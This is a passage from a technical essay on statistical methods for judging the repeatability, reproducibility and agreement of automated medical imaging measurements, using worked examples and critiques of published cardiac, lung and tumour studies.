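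Detecting real change can require an even larger study. Danzer and colleagues calculate that an investigator needs 139 patients to be 95% sure of detecting at least 75% of real changes that are four times the within-subject standard deviation.

A study can scan each patient more often instead of recruiting more patients, because the degrees of freedom equal the number of patients times one less than the number of scans per patient. Twelve patients with four scans each provide 36 degrees of freedom from 48 scans, while 35 patients with two scans each provide 35 from 70. But each of the twelve receives twice the radiation, and a group that small may not include the kinds of tumour that an algorithm measures badly. The formulas also assume one lesion per patient, so ten tumours in one person can't simply be counted as ten patients.

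### Splitting the variance

A patient who returns a year later may meet a different scanner, a different radiologist or different software. A mixed model gives each source of variation its own term:

measurement = overall average + patient + scanner + site + reader + algorithm + interaction + residual

Each term after the overall average is a random deviation with its own variance. The interaction is the deviation specific to one patient under one condition, as when a program repeatedly draws one tumour too large. The residual is the error that remains when a measurement is repeated under the same conditions, and its standard deviation is the within-subject standard deviation.

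Two measurements of one patient share the patient term, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If everything else changes, the remaining variances add up:

reproducibility coefficient = 2.77 × √(scanner + site + reader + algorithm + interaction + residual variance)

Suppose a group of hospitals uses algorithm A everywhere, so differences between algorithms add no variance. A's residual variance is 4, and scanners add another 4, sites 1, readers 1 and interactions 2. The total is 12, which gives a reproducibility coefficient of 9.6 points. If a patient changes hospital, doctors therefore need to see a fall of nearly 10 points before they can believe it is real, compared with 5.5 points if the patient returns to the same scanner and reader.

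Estimating the terms separately requires a suitable design. If every hospital has one scanner, the scanner's effect can't be separated from the hospital's. Measuring every patient under every condition can reveal the interaction, but separating it from the residual also requires repeat measurements under each condition. If each patient is measured under just one condition, the interaction can't be detected. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that investigators often can't study each source separately, and their model combines all the conditions into one term.

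The number of scanners matters as much as the number of patients. With three scanners, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between scanners runs from about half to six times the estimate, even with thousands of patients. With only two algorithms, it is better to estimate the difference between them directly. If a hospital replaces algorithm A with algorithm B, the measured ejection fraction of a patient whose heart has not changed will fall by 4 points on average, and for 95% of such patients the change will be between a fall of 12.8 points and a rise of 4.8.

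### Twelve algorithms and 31 tumours

*Inter-Method Performance Study of Tumor Volumetry Assessment on Computed Tomography Test-Retest Data* reports a challenge in which industry and academic groups used 12 algorithms to measure 31 lung tumours, one per patient, on pairs of scans from the archive's 15-minute study. The tumours had a median volume of about 9 ml.

Four algorithms had repeatability coefficients of 13% or 14%, five were between 20% and 24%, two were near 50%, and one was at 100%. With 31 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a coefficient of 13% is about 10% to 17%, so the order of the best four means little. The gap between them and the worst three is far too large to be due to chance.

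Nine of the 12 algorithms met precision requirements similar to those in the QIBA profile. The investigators concluded that any of the nine could measure a change in volume to within ±14% for tumours larger than 10 mm. The results for individual algorithms do not fully support this, since only four had a repeatability coefficient of 14% or less. With one of the other algorithms, an apparent growth of 18% could be measurement error.

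These percentages also exclude 34 of the 740 readings, which the investigators considered anomalous. Excluding them made little difference for most algorithms, but for one of the best four it reduced the coefficient from 7,557 mm³ to 1,871 mm³. That algorithm was very consistent except when it failed, so a hospital would need to know how often it fails and whether anyone would notice the failures.

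Changing algorithms between scans added much more error. The reproducibility coefficient was 58% for the best four algorithms, 70% for the nine that met the requirements, and 84% for all but the worst. If errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, a coefficient of 70% means an unchanged tumour could appear to double or halve when a hospital switches from one acceptable algorithm to another.

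In the mixed model, the algorithm accounted for about three times as much variance as the residual. The ratio was two to one for tumours that met QIBA's criteria for being measurable and five to one for the 11 that did not. Some of those 11 had spread into surrounding tissue or were attached to other structures. Letting people edit the outlines improved agreement between algorithms on large tumours but slightly worsened it on small ones.

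### Programs that always give the same answer

Many AI programs are deterministic, meaning they return the same number every time they process the same image. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such a program in *Lipoprotein(a) and plaque progression* to measure plaque, the deposits that narrow the heart's arteries, in 453 patients. They state that reanalysing a scan gives identical results, regardless of who does it or when.

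Running a deterministic program twice on each scan would give a repeatability coefficient of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that any measured change, even a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, was real. A program that returned an ejection fraction of 60% for every heart would also have a repeatability coefficient of zero.

The test fails because the patient's next scan will be a different image. The noise will differ, and so may the patient's heart rate, breathing and the brightness of the contrast agent. Even a deterministic program will then give a different number, and the difference can be large. For example, a faint piece of plaque may be just bright enough for the program to detect on one scan but not on the next, which removes its whole volume from the total. Detecting this kind of error requires scanning the patient again.

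A deterministic program has the advantage of removing variation between readers. In Chen and colleagues' study, some of this variation remained because an observer corrected obvious failures by hand. Some patients also had their follow-up scan on a newer model of scanner, which adds variation that a deterministic program cannot remove.

The same limit applies to programs that need a person to start them. In *A Comparison of Lung Nodule Segmentation Algorithms*, the three programs had repeatability coefficients of 1.3 to 2.6 ml when restarted on the same scan, and a hospital could not use these as cutoffs for real growth. On a scale where 1 means identical outlines, the average overlap was 0.95 between reruns of the same program and 0.81 between different programs.

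### AI plaque measurements on repeat scans

In *High scan-rescan repeatability of AI-enabled coronary plaque quantification from coronary CT angiography*, Lenell, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people at two US centres who each had two scans with the same protocol. Eleven had both scans on the same day because parts of the first were unclear. The other 19 had them up to 100 days apart (median 15 days). AI software outlined the arteries, and two readers compared the scans side by side and adjusted the outlines where they thought it necessary. The investigators averaged the two readers' results.

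The median total plaque volume was about 160 mm³, and the average absolute difference between scans was 15 mm³. Lenell and colleagues report a repeatability coefficient of 25.5 mm³ and suggest using their coefficients to tell real change from measurement error. But they calculated the 25.5 mm³ figure from the standard deviation of the absolute differences, which vary less than the signed differences, so it is too small.

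Their limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the signed differences, are −41.3 and +36.6 mm³. Half the distance between them, 39 mm³, is the repeatability coefficient by the usual definition. If the differences are normally distributed, a cutoff of 25.5 mm³ would flag about one unchanged patient in five, instead of one in twenty. With only 30 people, the upper bound on the true coefficient is about 50 mm³.

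Danzer and colleagues' model requires each measurement to be made without knowledge of the earlier one, but Lenell and colleagues' readers could see both scans and edit the outlines to match. Reading side by side is fair if hospitals will read scans the same way, as an expert consensus document recommends. But a reader who tends to make outlines match may also hide some real change, and a zero-change study cannot detect this. Lenell and colleagues also had no comparison group in which each scan was read without the other, so their study cannot show how much side-by-side reading helped.

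The study does offer a useful comparison of two ways to classify plaque by brightness, one with cutoffs adjusted to each scan and the other with fixed cutoffs. For plaque without calcium, the limits of agreement were −32.8 to +28.5 mm³ with adjusted cutoffs and −45.1 to +46.1 mm³ with fixed ones. A few patients with very large differences caused most of the gap between the two methods. Editing of the outlines can't explain the gap, because both methods used the same outlines.

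A coefficient of 39 mm³ is large compared with how much plaque grows in a year. Among Chen and colleagues' patients with normal levels of lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, total plaque volume grew by an average of about 3.6 mm³ a year before adjustment for other factors. At that rate, plaque would take more than ten years to grow by 39 mm³. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different software. A trial can still detect such slow growth because random errors largely average out over hundreds of patients, but a doctor assessing one patient can't rely on this averaging.

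### Sending the same people to three scanners

Investigators can study reproducibility by scanning the same volunteers at several hospitals. In *A multicenter study on the comparability of myocardial strain values*, Goetze, Chen and colleagues (2025) scanned 15 healthy volunteers on MRI scanners from three manufacturers at three German centres within five months. They analysed all 45 scans with two software packages, Medis and CVI, to measure ejection fraction and strain (the percentage by which the heart muscle shortens or thickens during a beat).

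| | Largest average difference between scanners | Average difference between packages |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 0.9 | less than 0.1 |
| Longitudinal strain (shortening along the heart) | 1.3 | 4.6 to 5.7 |
| Circumferential strain (shortening around the heart) | 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Radial strain (thickening of the wall) | 4.5 | 18 to 20 |

At the first centre, the software packages Medis and CVI measured average longitudinal shortening of 21.8% and 17.2% from the same scans. For strain, the choice of package affected the average result more than the choice of scanner. For ejection fraction, the packages agreed almost perfectly on average. Good agreement on one measurement is therefore no reason to expect it on another, even when the same software computes both from the same images.

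Goetze and colleagues conclude that longitudinal and circumferential strain are highly reproducible between scanners. This is true of the averages but less so for individuals. When a volunteer moved from one scanner to another, the change in longitudinal strain could be about 4 or 5 points above or below the average change, which is a lot given that the volunteers' values mostly lay within a few points of one another. For ejection fraction, the corresponding figure was 3 to 6 points, depending on the scanners and the package.

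The scanners may not have caused all of these differences. Nobody was scanned twice on the same scanner, so the study cannot separate a scanner's effect on an individual's measurements from the error that would appear between repeat scans on one scanner. The volunteers were also young (average age 24) and all had normal ejection fractions, so the results may not hold for patients with weak hearts.

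The differences between packages may also change over time. Goetze and colleagues note that earlier studies of similarly healthy groups found significantly different strain values with different releases of the same software. If a hospital installs an update between a patient's visits, it should treat the update as a change of algorithm until someone has measured the same scans with both versions.

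## Measures of agreement and how they can rank algorithms differently

Algorithm B has a slightly lower root mean squared error than A, but A is clearly better for following one patient over time. Many published comparisons report an index of agreement instead of either criterion. There are several such indices, and Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, name the limits of agreement and the concordance correlation coefficient as the most widely used.

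The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion. *A scoping review of statistical methods* (Brousseau, Ivankovic and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 publications that analysed clinical measurements with limits of agreement, usually alongside another method. In ten of them, the conclusion about whether two instruments agreed depended on the analysis, and in nine of those, the limits of agreement gave the less favourable conclusion. The count is approximate because some publications did not state a conclusion and the reviewers had to infer it.

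A and B show how such conflicts arise. The calculations below compare their readings with true values that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The calculations assume that the true values are known exactly, since a reference standard would add its own error.

### Correlation

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

correlation = covariance ÷ (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other)

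The covariance is the average product of the two measurements' deviations from their own means. When the slope is 1, it equals the variance of the true values, here 100. The correlation with the truth is 0.98 for A and 0.93 for B, so correlation ranks A higher. Both correlations would be the same if A added 40 points to every reading instead of 4. Vallejos (2026) explains in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* that correlation measures closeness to any straight line, while agreement means closeness to the line on which both measurements are equal.

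Researchers still use correlation to judge measurements. *Evaluating Traditional, Deep Learning and Subfield Methods for Automatically Segmenting the Hippocampus* reports the correlation between manual and automatic volumes of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, along with measures of overlap and shape. The automatic volumes could correlate perfectly with the manual ones even if every automatic volume were 20% too large.

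### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's limits of agreement describe the differences themselves:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The limits of agreement run from 0.1 to 7.9 points for A and from −7.8 to 7.8 for B. Their midpoint shows the bias and their width shows the random error, so A is consistently high and B is erratic. Investigators then check whether both limits lie inside a range of differences that doctors would accept. Both algorithms pass if that range is ±8 points and fail if it is ±5.

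The limits usually accompany a plot of each difference against the average of the two measurements. The plot can reveal two problems that a single pair of limits does not show. One is proportional bias, where the average difference changes with the size of the measurement. For example, suppose the earlier algorithm, with an intercept of −5 and a slope of 1.1, has a within-subject standard deviation of 2. In patients whose true values average 50, its mean difference from the truth is zero and its limits are about ±4.4. But 95% of its errors lie between −5.9 and +1.9 for patients with a true value of 30, and between −1.9 and +5.9 for patients with a true value of 70.

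The other problem is scatter that widens as the measurement grows. Suppose half the tumours in a study have a volume of 1 ml and half 20 ml, and an unbiased program has a random error of 10% of the volume. The overall limits are ±2.8 ml, which is far too wide for the small tumours, whose errors mostly stay within 0.2 ml, and too narrow for the large ones, whose errors reach 3.9 ml. Using percentages or logarithms solves this, as it did for bias.

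The plot can also show a false trend. B has a slope of exactly 1, but its errors rise by about 0.8 points for every 10-point increase in the average of its reading and the true value. This happens because a reading that is too high by chance raises both the error and the average. Plotting the errors against the true value, when it is known, avoids the problem.

Limits of agreement can also be too narrow if they ignore repeated measurements of the same patient. Parker and colleagues compared breath counts from a chest band and a reference device in 21 people with chronic lung disease. Limits that ignored the repeated readings ran from −6.4 to 3.2 breaths per minute, while a model that accounted for them gave limits of −11.6 to 8.4. Imaging studies with several tumours per patient have the same problem.

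The limits are also only estimates. In a well-known comparison of two devices that measure how fast people can breathe out, tabulated by Brousseau and colleagues, the lower limit from 17 participants was −80 litres per minute, with a 95% confidence interval from −114 to −45.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between patients:

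ICC = patient variance ÷ (patient variance + error variance)

The form of the ICC determines what the error variance includes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists four questions for choosing a form. The questions are meant for human raters, but they also work for algorithms.

- Do the same algorithms measure every patient? If so, a two-way model can separate differences between algorithms from the remaining error. A one-way model lumps them together.
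- Do the algorithms stand for a larger population? Readers who represent all future readers call for random effects. Two named products that a hospital might buy call for fixed effects.
- Will users rely on one measurement or on an average? For repeat readings by B, the ICC is 0.86 for a single reading and 0.96 for the average of four. A hospital that scans each patient once should look at the 0.86.
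- Does a constant difference between methods count as error? It does for absolute agreement but not for consistency.

The last question reverses the ranking of A and B. When the true value takes the place of the second method, the two forms are

ICC for consistency = covariance ÷ average of the two variances

ICC for absolute agreement = covariance ÷ (average of the two variances + half the squared bias)

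For A, the average variance is 102 and half the squared bias is 8. Its ICC is therefore 0.98 for consistency and 0.91 for absolute agreement, while B's is 0.93 for both. Brousseau and colleagues give a simulated example with a similar gap, 0.99 for consistency and 0.855 for absolute agreement on the same data. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret an ICC unless the report states which form it used.

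### Concordance correlation

Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989 to measure closeness to the line of equality:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of one set + variance of the other + squared difference between the means)

A's concordance with the truth is 200 ÷ (100 + 104 + 16), or 0.91. B's is 200 ÷ (100 + 116), or 0.93, so B ranks higher. The ICC for absolute agreement gives the same values because the two formulas are equivalent here.

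Concordance is also the product of the Pearson correlation and a correction factor for differences in mean and spread. For A, the correlation is 0.98 and the correction factor is 0.93. For B, they are 0.93 and almost 1. Publishing both values shows why each algorithm falls short of perfect agreement. Vallejos calls the correlation "precision", but it depends on how much the patients differ, so it is not precision in the sense of repeatability.

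A formula by Pandit and Schuller, which Vallejos reviews, connects concordance to mean squared error:

concordance = 1 ÷ (1 + mean squared error ÷ (2 × covariance))

A and B have the same covariance with the truth, so concordance must rank them in the same order as mean squared error. When slopes differ, the two measures can rank algorithms differently. For example, two algorithms with slopes of 0.9 and 1.1 might both be correct on average at 50 points and have a random error variance of 15. Both would have a mean squared error of 16, but their concordances would be 0.92 and 0.93. The algorithm that exaggerates differences between patients has a higher concordance than the one that shrinks them by the same proportion. This difference in concordance is small, but it is nearly as large as the difference between A and B.

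### Total deviation index and coverage probability

The remaining two measures use the size of the error directly. Coverage probability is the share of measurements whose error stays within a tolerance fixed in advance. The total deviation index starts from the share, often 95%, and gives the tolerance needed to reach it. If the errors are normally distributed,

coverage = Φ((tolerance − bias) ÷ standard deviation) − Φ((−tolerance − bias) ÷ standard deviation)

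where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The standard deviation is that of the errors.

With a tolerance of 5 points, coverage is 69% for A and 79% for B. With a tolerance of 10 points, it is 99.9% for A and 98.8% for B. The ranking changes at about 6.5 points. A's errors cluster around 4 points, so many exceed 5 points but almost none exceed 10. B makes more small errors and more very large ones.

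The 95% total deviation index is 7.3 points for A and 7.8 for B, so A ranks higher. At 90%, they are practically tied at 6.6. At 80%, B ranks higher, with 5.1 against A's 5.7.

| Measure, compared with the truth | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 0.93 | A |
| Limits of agreement | 0.1 to 7.9 | −7.8 to 7.8 | A is narrower, B is centred on zero |
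| ICC for consistency | 0.98 | 0.93 | A |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.91 | 0.93 | B |
| Concordance correlation | 0.91 | 0.93 | B |
| 95% total deviation index | 7.3 | 7.8 | A |
| Within 5 points | 69% | 79% | B |
| Within 10 points | 99.9% | 98.8% | A |

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more indices, which should lead to the same conclusion. For A and B they don't, even though nobody has made a mistake. An investigator who calculates all the indices and then chooses which to publish can make either algorithm look better, which is a good reason to fix the measure and the tolerance before seeing the data. Vallejos also recommends plotting coverage against the tolerance, which would show the curves for A and B crossing at 6.5 points.

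Even the formula used for a single measure can change the ranking. Parker and colleagues use Lin's simpler approximation to the 95% total deviation index, which is 1.96 times the root mean squared error. It gives 8.8 for A and 7.8 for B, which ranks B first. Escaramís, Ascaso and Carrasco (2010), in *The Total Deviation Index estimated by Tolerance Intervals*, note that the approximation can be too pessimistic when the bias is large relative to the random error, as it is for A, whose bias is twice its standard deviation. The bias in Parker and colleagues' data was relatively small, so the approximation caused little error.

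The total deviation index also differs slightly from the outer limit of agreement, which is 7.9 for A. The limits of agreement leave out 2.5% of the errors on each side of the mean. The index uses a range centred on zero, and nearly all the errors it leaves out for A are on the high side.

### Conflicting verdicts on real segmentation programs

Dzikunu, Toosi and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantitative Measurements from Automated Deep Segmentations of PSMA PET/CT*, applied most of these measures to one set of results. They trained three types of neural network to outline recurrent prostate cancer on PET/CT scans, each with four loss functions (the quantity a network learns to minimise). They compared measurements from the networks' outlines with those from a physician's outlines in 57 test patients.

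For the highest tracer uptake in the tumours, the SegResNet network came within 20% of the physician's value in more than 80% of patients with every loss function. The best result for either of the other network types was 78%. Yet SegResNet generally had the lowest concordance across the six quantities in the study. With two of the loss functions, a prediction far from the physician's value also widened SegResNet's limits of agreement for uptake. All errors above 20% affect coverage (the share of patients within 20%) equally, but concordance depends on squared errors, so one very large error can pull it down. The lead in coverage is uncertain, because with 57 patients a coverage of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

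Average agreement also hid poor results in individual patients. Trained with the investigators' own loss function, Attention U-Net passed a test of whether its average lesion count was within 20% of the physician's average, but its count met that tolerance in only 54% of patients. The tolerance was strict for individual patients because none had more than five lesions, and for a patient with one to four, the count had to be exactly right.

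Limits of agreement are calculated from the differences in the data, but Dzikunu and colleagues used the term for lines on their Bland-Altman plots at ±20% of the average reference value, a tolerance chosen in advance. Their 95% total deviation index is the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but with 57 patients it depends on the three or four largest errors.

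### Combining bias and precision or reporting them separately

Aggregate measures of agreement combine bias and random error into one number. They include mean squared error, concordance, the ICC for absolute agreement, coverage probability and the total deviation index. A disaggregate analysis reports bias and random error separately. Obuchowski and colleagues cover both approaches.

A doctor with a single reading needs to know how wrong it could be, whatever the cause, and an aggregate measure describes this total error in the original units. It can also show when a bias and a standard deviation that are each acceptable together produce too many large errors. Suppose a hospital accepts any algorithm whose bias is at most 4 points and whose within-subject standard deviation is at most 4. A and B both qualify, and 98% of A's readings and 95% of B's fall within 8 points of the truth. An algorithm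 with a bias of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 would also qualify, but only 84% of its readings would be that close.

However, an aggregate measure does not show what to fix. The total deviation indices of A and B are similar, at 7.3 and 7.8. If the hospital subtracts 4 points from every reading by A, A's index falls to 3.9, but B's index can't be lowered this way because B has no bias. A's constant bias also worsens its aggregate measures when the aim is to measure change, which a constant bias doesn't affect.

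Escaramís and colleagues give an example in which the bias hardly mattered. They compared a manual and an automatic blood pressure device in 384 people, and clinicians wanted a large proportion of the differences to be within 10 mmHg. The 90% total deviation index was 17.3 mmHg, well above that limit. The average difference was only 2.2 mmHg, so recalibration would have achieved little. Escaramís and colleagues point out that a device this variable isn't interchangeable even with itself, since two readings from the same device had a 90% index of about 17 mmHg.

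Reporting bias and standard deviation separately gives more information than a combined measure such as concordance. Every entry in the table above can be calculated from the bias and standard deviation of A and B and the spread of the patients' true values. The reverse calculation is impossible because a concordance of 0.91 could come from a bias of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, or from other combinations. *A Bayesian framework for performance assessment and comparison* (Smith and Beichel, 2019) estimates bias and variability for tumour volumes measured on PET scans by hand and with seven semi-automated programs.

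The calculation from separate figures assumes normally distributed errors, which a program that occasionally fails badly won't have. Parker and colleagues recommend considering coverage probability alongside a plot of the raw data, and examining what underlies any summary index when devices disagree. A sensible report of an algorithm comparison would give the bias and the within-subject standard deviation at several sizes, plus the observed share of patients within the clinical tolerance.

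### The same algorithm in a different population

Algorithm A has a concordance of 0.91 in patients whose true values have a standard deviation of 10. If the patients' true values varied more or less, the concordance would change even though the algorithms stayed the same.

| Standard deviation of true values | Concordance of A | Concordance of B | Root mean squared error of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
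| 5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 4.5 and 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.5 and 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.0 |

Concordance depends on the size of an algorithm's error relative to the differences between patients. An investigator could therefore raise concordance without reducing the error by adding healthy volunteers and people with severe heart failure to a study of ordinary patients. The ICC and the Pearson correlation have the same weakness.

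The blood pressure study shows the effect in real data. When Escaramís and colleagues included sex, age and heart rate in their model, the variance between people fell from 380 to 221, because these factors explained part of it. The measurement error and the total deviation index stayed the same. From their estimates, the concordance for the same readings would be 0.87 before the adjustment and 0.80 after it.

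Poor agreement can look good when measurements vary widely between patients. A later reanalysis of the comparison of devices that measure how fast people breathe out found a concordance of 0.94 and classed this as agreement. But the limits of agreement were −84 to 80 litres per minute, and a difference of more than 10 litres per minute would have mattered.

Such indices are therefore comparable across studies only if the patients had a similar spread of values. A program with a concordance of 0.95 in one study may have larger errors than a program with 0.85 in another. The comparison is fairer when both programs measure the same patients in one study, though it still depends on how the index weights bias relative to random error.

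*Health status in routine clinical practice* describes coverage probability and the total deviation index as independent of the range of the data. This is true for A and B, whose errors are the same at every true value, but not for tumour volumes, where a study with larger tumours will usually have a larger total deviation index in cubic millimetres.

Papers also use different verbal labels for the same values. *Health status in routine clinical practice* calls an ICC above 0.80 "excellent". *Improved Image Quality of Virtual Monochromatic Images with Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* uses "excellent" only from 0.90 and calls 0.75 to 0.90 "good". *The effect of iterative reconstruction on computed tomography assessment of emphysema* rates any concordance below 0.90 as "poor". Since concordance and the ICC for absolute agreement can be equal, a value of 0.85 could be excellent, good or poor.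 *Estimated GFR in autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease* describes a concordance above 0.90 as "optimal", while the emphysema study would call 0.91 "moderate".

Even if every study used the same scale, an algorithm's rating would still depend on the choice of patients. On the CT study's scale, algorithm A is rated moderate in the original population, poor in the narrower one and "substantial" in the wider one. Geijer and colleagues say there is no direct connection between the value of an index and its clinical usefulness.

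### Overlap scores and the quantity that matters

Developers of segmentation programs often report the Dice score, which measures how much the program's outline overlaps a reference outline:

Dice = 2 × shared voxels ÷ (voxels in the program's outline + voxels in the reference outline)

The Dice score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. Suppose the reference region has 100 voxels. One program marks 80 voxels, all inside the reference region, so its Dice score is (2 × 80) ÷ (80 + 100), or 0.89. A second program marks 100 voxels and shares 89 of them with the reference, so its score is (2 × 89) ÷ (100 + 100), also 0.89. The volume error is −20% for the first program but zero for the second, because the second missed 11 voxels and wrongly included another 11.

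The Dice score does limit how wrong the volume can be. The volume is smallest when the program's outline lies entirely inside the reference, and largest when it entirely surrounds it. This gives

smallest possible volume ÷ reference volume = Dice ÷ (2 − Dice)

largest possible volume ÷ reference volume = (2 − Dice) ÷ Dice

A Dice score of 0.89 is compatible with a volume error anywhere from −20% to +25%. In *Artificial intelligence for white matter hyperintensity segmentation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of programs that outline bright spots on brain MRI, a sign of disease in the small blood vessels. They stress the need to quantify these spots accurately, but their main outcome was the Dice score, which averaged 0.78 in the general cohorts. In a single patient, that score is compatible with a volume error from −36% to +56%. The pooled score is evidence that the programs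 find roughly the right places, but only weak evidence of how accurately they measure volume.

The Dice score also depends on the size of the object. A boundary drawn 0.2 mm too far out on all sides gives a score of about 0.89 for a sphere 5 mm across and 0.97 for one 20 mm across. A program tested on large tumours can therefore have a higher score than one tested on small tumours even if it draws boundaries no better. *A-eye*, a study of automatic segmentation of the eye, notes this disadvantage for small structures. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* finds no universally accepted Dice threshold for clinical use and advises interpreting scores according to the gland, type of scan, reference and purpose.

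In published comparisons, algorithms with high overlap scores have still shown consistent bias. *Deep learning for vessel segmentation and flow analysis* measured blood flow in five large vessels with a program whose median Dice score was 0.91. The ICC between automatic and manual flow volumes was above 0.95, but the automatic volumes were 2.2% to 6.7% higher, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five vessels. Neither the Dice score nor the ICC shows the direction or size of this bias.

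*Noninvasive MGMT-promotor methylation prediction in high grade gliomas* found a much larger error in brain tumours. For dead tissue inside the tumour, the program DeepBraTumIA had a median Dice score of 0.67 in 37 patients. Its average volume was about two and a half times the manual average of 5,405 mm³, a difference of 7,946 mm³. For the swelling around the tumour, the median Dice score was 0.84, and the program's average volume was about 8% too low.

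Algorithms can also rank differently depending on whether they are compared by overlap or by the quantity being measured. In Dzikunu and colleagues' study, SegResNet generally had higher Dice scores than Attention U-Net, but Attention U-Net had better concordance for the measurements. Overlap is still useful when the location of the boundary matters, as it does in planning radiotherapy. It can also help detect when a program gets the right volume by outlining the wrong tissue. If a program is meant to report a volume, the investigator should compare volumes as well.

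Some studies do this with an index called volume similarity, which has at least two definitions. In *Hypothalamus and intracranial volume segmentation at the group level*, equal volumes score 1, and an overestimate and an underestimate lower the score equally if they are the same size relative to the combined volume. In the hippocampus study, equal volumes score 0, and the sign shows whether the program overestimated or underestimated. Only the signed version can reveal bias, and a signed percentage error is easier to understand than either version.

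*Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* describes a challenge to outline COVID-19 damage on lung CT scans, which scored overlap, boundary distance and volume error separately. The organisers ranked the entries with a toolkit that tests every pair of programs for statistical differences. The toolkit was developed because earlier research had found that rankings can change with the metric and the ranking scheme. The organisers also compared two sets of human annotations on 245 scans. The median Dice score between the two sets was 0.76. The median volume error was 18%, but the mean was 60%, so a few scans with very large disagreements must have raised the mean.

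## Reference standards that contain error

The comparisons of A and B so far have assumed that the investigator knows each patient's true ejection fraction. In practice, the investigator usually has only a cardiologist's measurement, which also contains error. An investigator who treats this measurement as the truth will count the cardiologist's errors as the algorithm's.

Not everyone distinguishes a reference standard like this from a gold standard, which by agreement counts as correct. The HTA Glossary, a dictionary for people who assess health technologies, lists "gold standard" as a synonym for "reference standard". Kessler and colleagues are stricter and hold that nobody can evaluate bias when the true value is unknown. An AI program's reported "bias" relative to a cardiologist is therefore only the average difference between their measurements, and either could be wrong.

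### What can stand in for the true value

Most studies use an expert's tracing as the reference standard. To measure ejection fraction on ultrasound, a reader outlines the inside of the left ventricle when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, usually in two views, and software calculates the volumes. Leclerc, Smistad and colleagues built a public dataset called CAMUS this way (*Deep Learning for Segmentation using an Open Large-Scale Dataset in 2D Echocardiography*, 2019). One cardiologist traced the hearts of all 500 patients. Two colleagues also traced 50 of them, and the first cardiologist retraced those 50 seven months later.

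When one reader draws all the outlines, they are consistent, but the reference reflects that reader's habits. *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for studies of segmentation programs, favours outlines from several experts and calls for investigators to report how they handled disagreements. Using several experts takes a lot of labour, though. In an earlier project that Leclerc and colleagues describe, three cardiologists needed more than ten months to outline 45 three-dimensional recordings.

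A panel can vote, or discuss each case until its members agree, but the result may depend on the procedure. *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules* (Dodd, Wagner and colleagues, 2004) describes a study by Revesz and colleagues that compared three methods of chest imaging under four rules for determining the truth. Depending on the rule, any of the three methods could beat the other two, generally with statistical significance. Dodd and colleagues suggest checking how far the conclusions depend on the definition of truth. This takes little extra work if the investigator has kept each reader's separate opinion.

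An advantage of using another imaging method as the reference is that its errors come from a different image, so they have less in common with the algorithm's. But imaging methods can disagree widely even when experts make the measurements. *Variability in Ejection Fraction Measured By Echocardiography, Gated Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography* (Pellikka, She and colleagues, 2018) compared ejection fractions from ultrasound, SPECT and MRI in patients with coronary artery disease and weak hearts. A separate specialist laboratory measured each type of scan without seeing the others' results. The limits of agreement were 28 percentage points wide between ultrasound and SPECT, 30 between SPECT and MRI, and 35 between ultrasound and MRI. Results were similar for scans made on the same day, so real changes in the heart probably explain little of the disagreement.

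The average difference between ultrasound and MRI also varies from study to study. *Effects of Different LVEF Assessed by Echocardiography and CMR* found that ultrasound gave ejection fractions averaging 5.9 points higher than MRI in 500 patients. Reyes-Toledo, David-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, found a difference of only 0.6 points in 63 people. Ultrasound underestimated the volume of the full ventricle by 44 ml, but it also underestimated the volume of the emptied ventricle, and the two errors largely cancelled in the ejection fraction. A program that traced every ultrasound image perfectly could still appear biased when compared with MRI.

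Doctors can also measure from inside the body, for example by imaging plaque in an artery with a small ultrasound probe on the tip of a catheter. Someone still has to outline the plaque on those images, and only patients with a medical reason for the procedure undergo it.

Examining tissue under a microscope is the best way to tell whether a lung nodule is cancer, but a poor way to check its volume, because lung tissue collapses once a surgeon removes it. Dodd and colleagues also point out that many nodules never reach a pathologist, because it would be unethical to operate on people whose nodules are unlikely to be malignant. The nodules with a tissue result are therefore an unusual sample, and are probably larger and more suspicious than those a screening programme would see.

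### How a noisy reader hides the difference between A and B

Suppose that two expert readings of the same heart agree within 10 points 95% of the time. The standard deviation of their difference is then 10 ÷ 1.96, or 5.1 points, and dividing by √2 gives 3.6 points for a single reader. If the reader's errors are independent of the algorithm's,

variance of the difference = variance of the algorithm's error + variance of the reader's error

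The reader contributes a variance of 13. The limits of agreement are 3.92 standard deviations wide, so even an algorithm with no error would have limits about 14 points wide. For A, the standard deviation of the differences is √(4 + 13), or 4.1, so the limits are 16 points wide. For B, it is √(16 + 13), or 5.4, and the limits are 21 points wide. B's random error is twice A's, but its limits are only 1.3 times as wide.

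| Reader's standard deviation | Width for an error-free algorithm | Width for A | Width for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true value known) | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 2.3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 3.6 | 14 | 16 | 21 |
| 6.0 | 24 | 25 | 28 |

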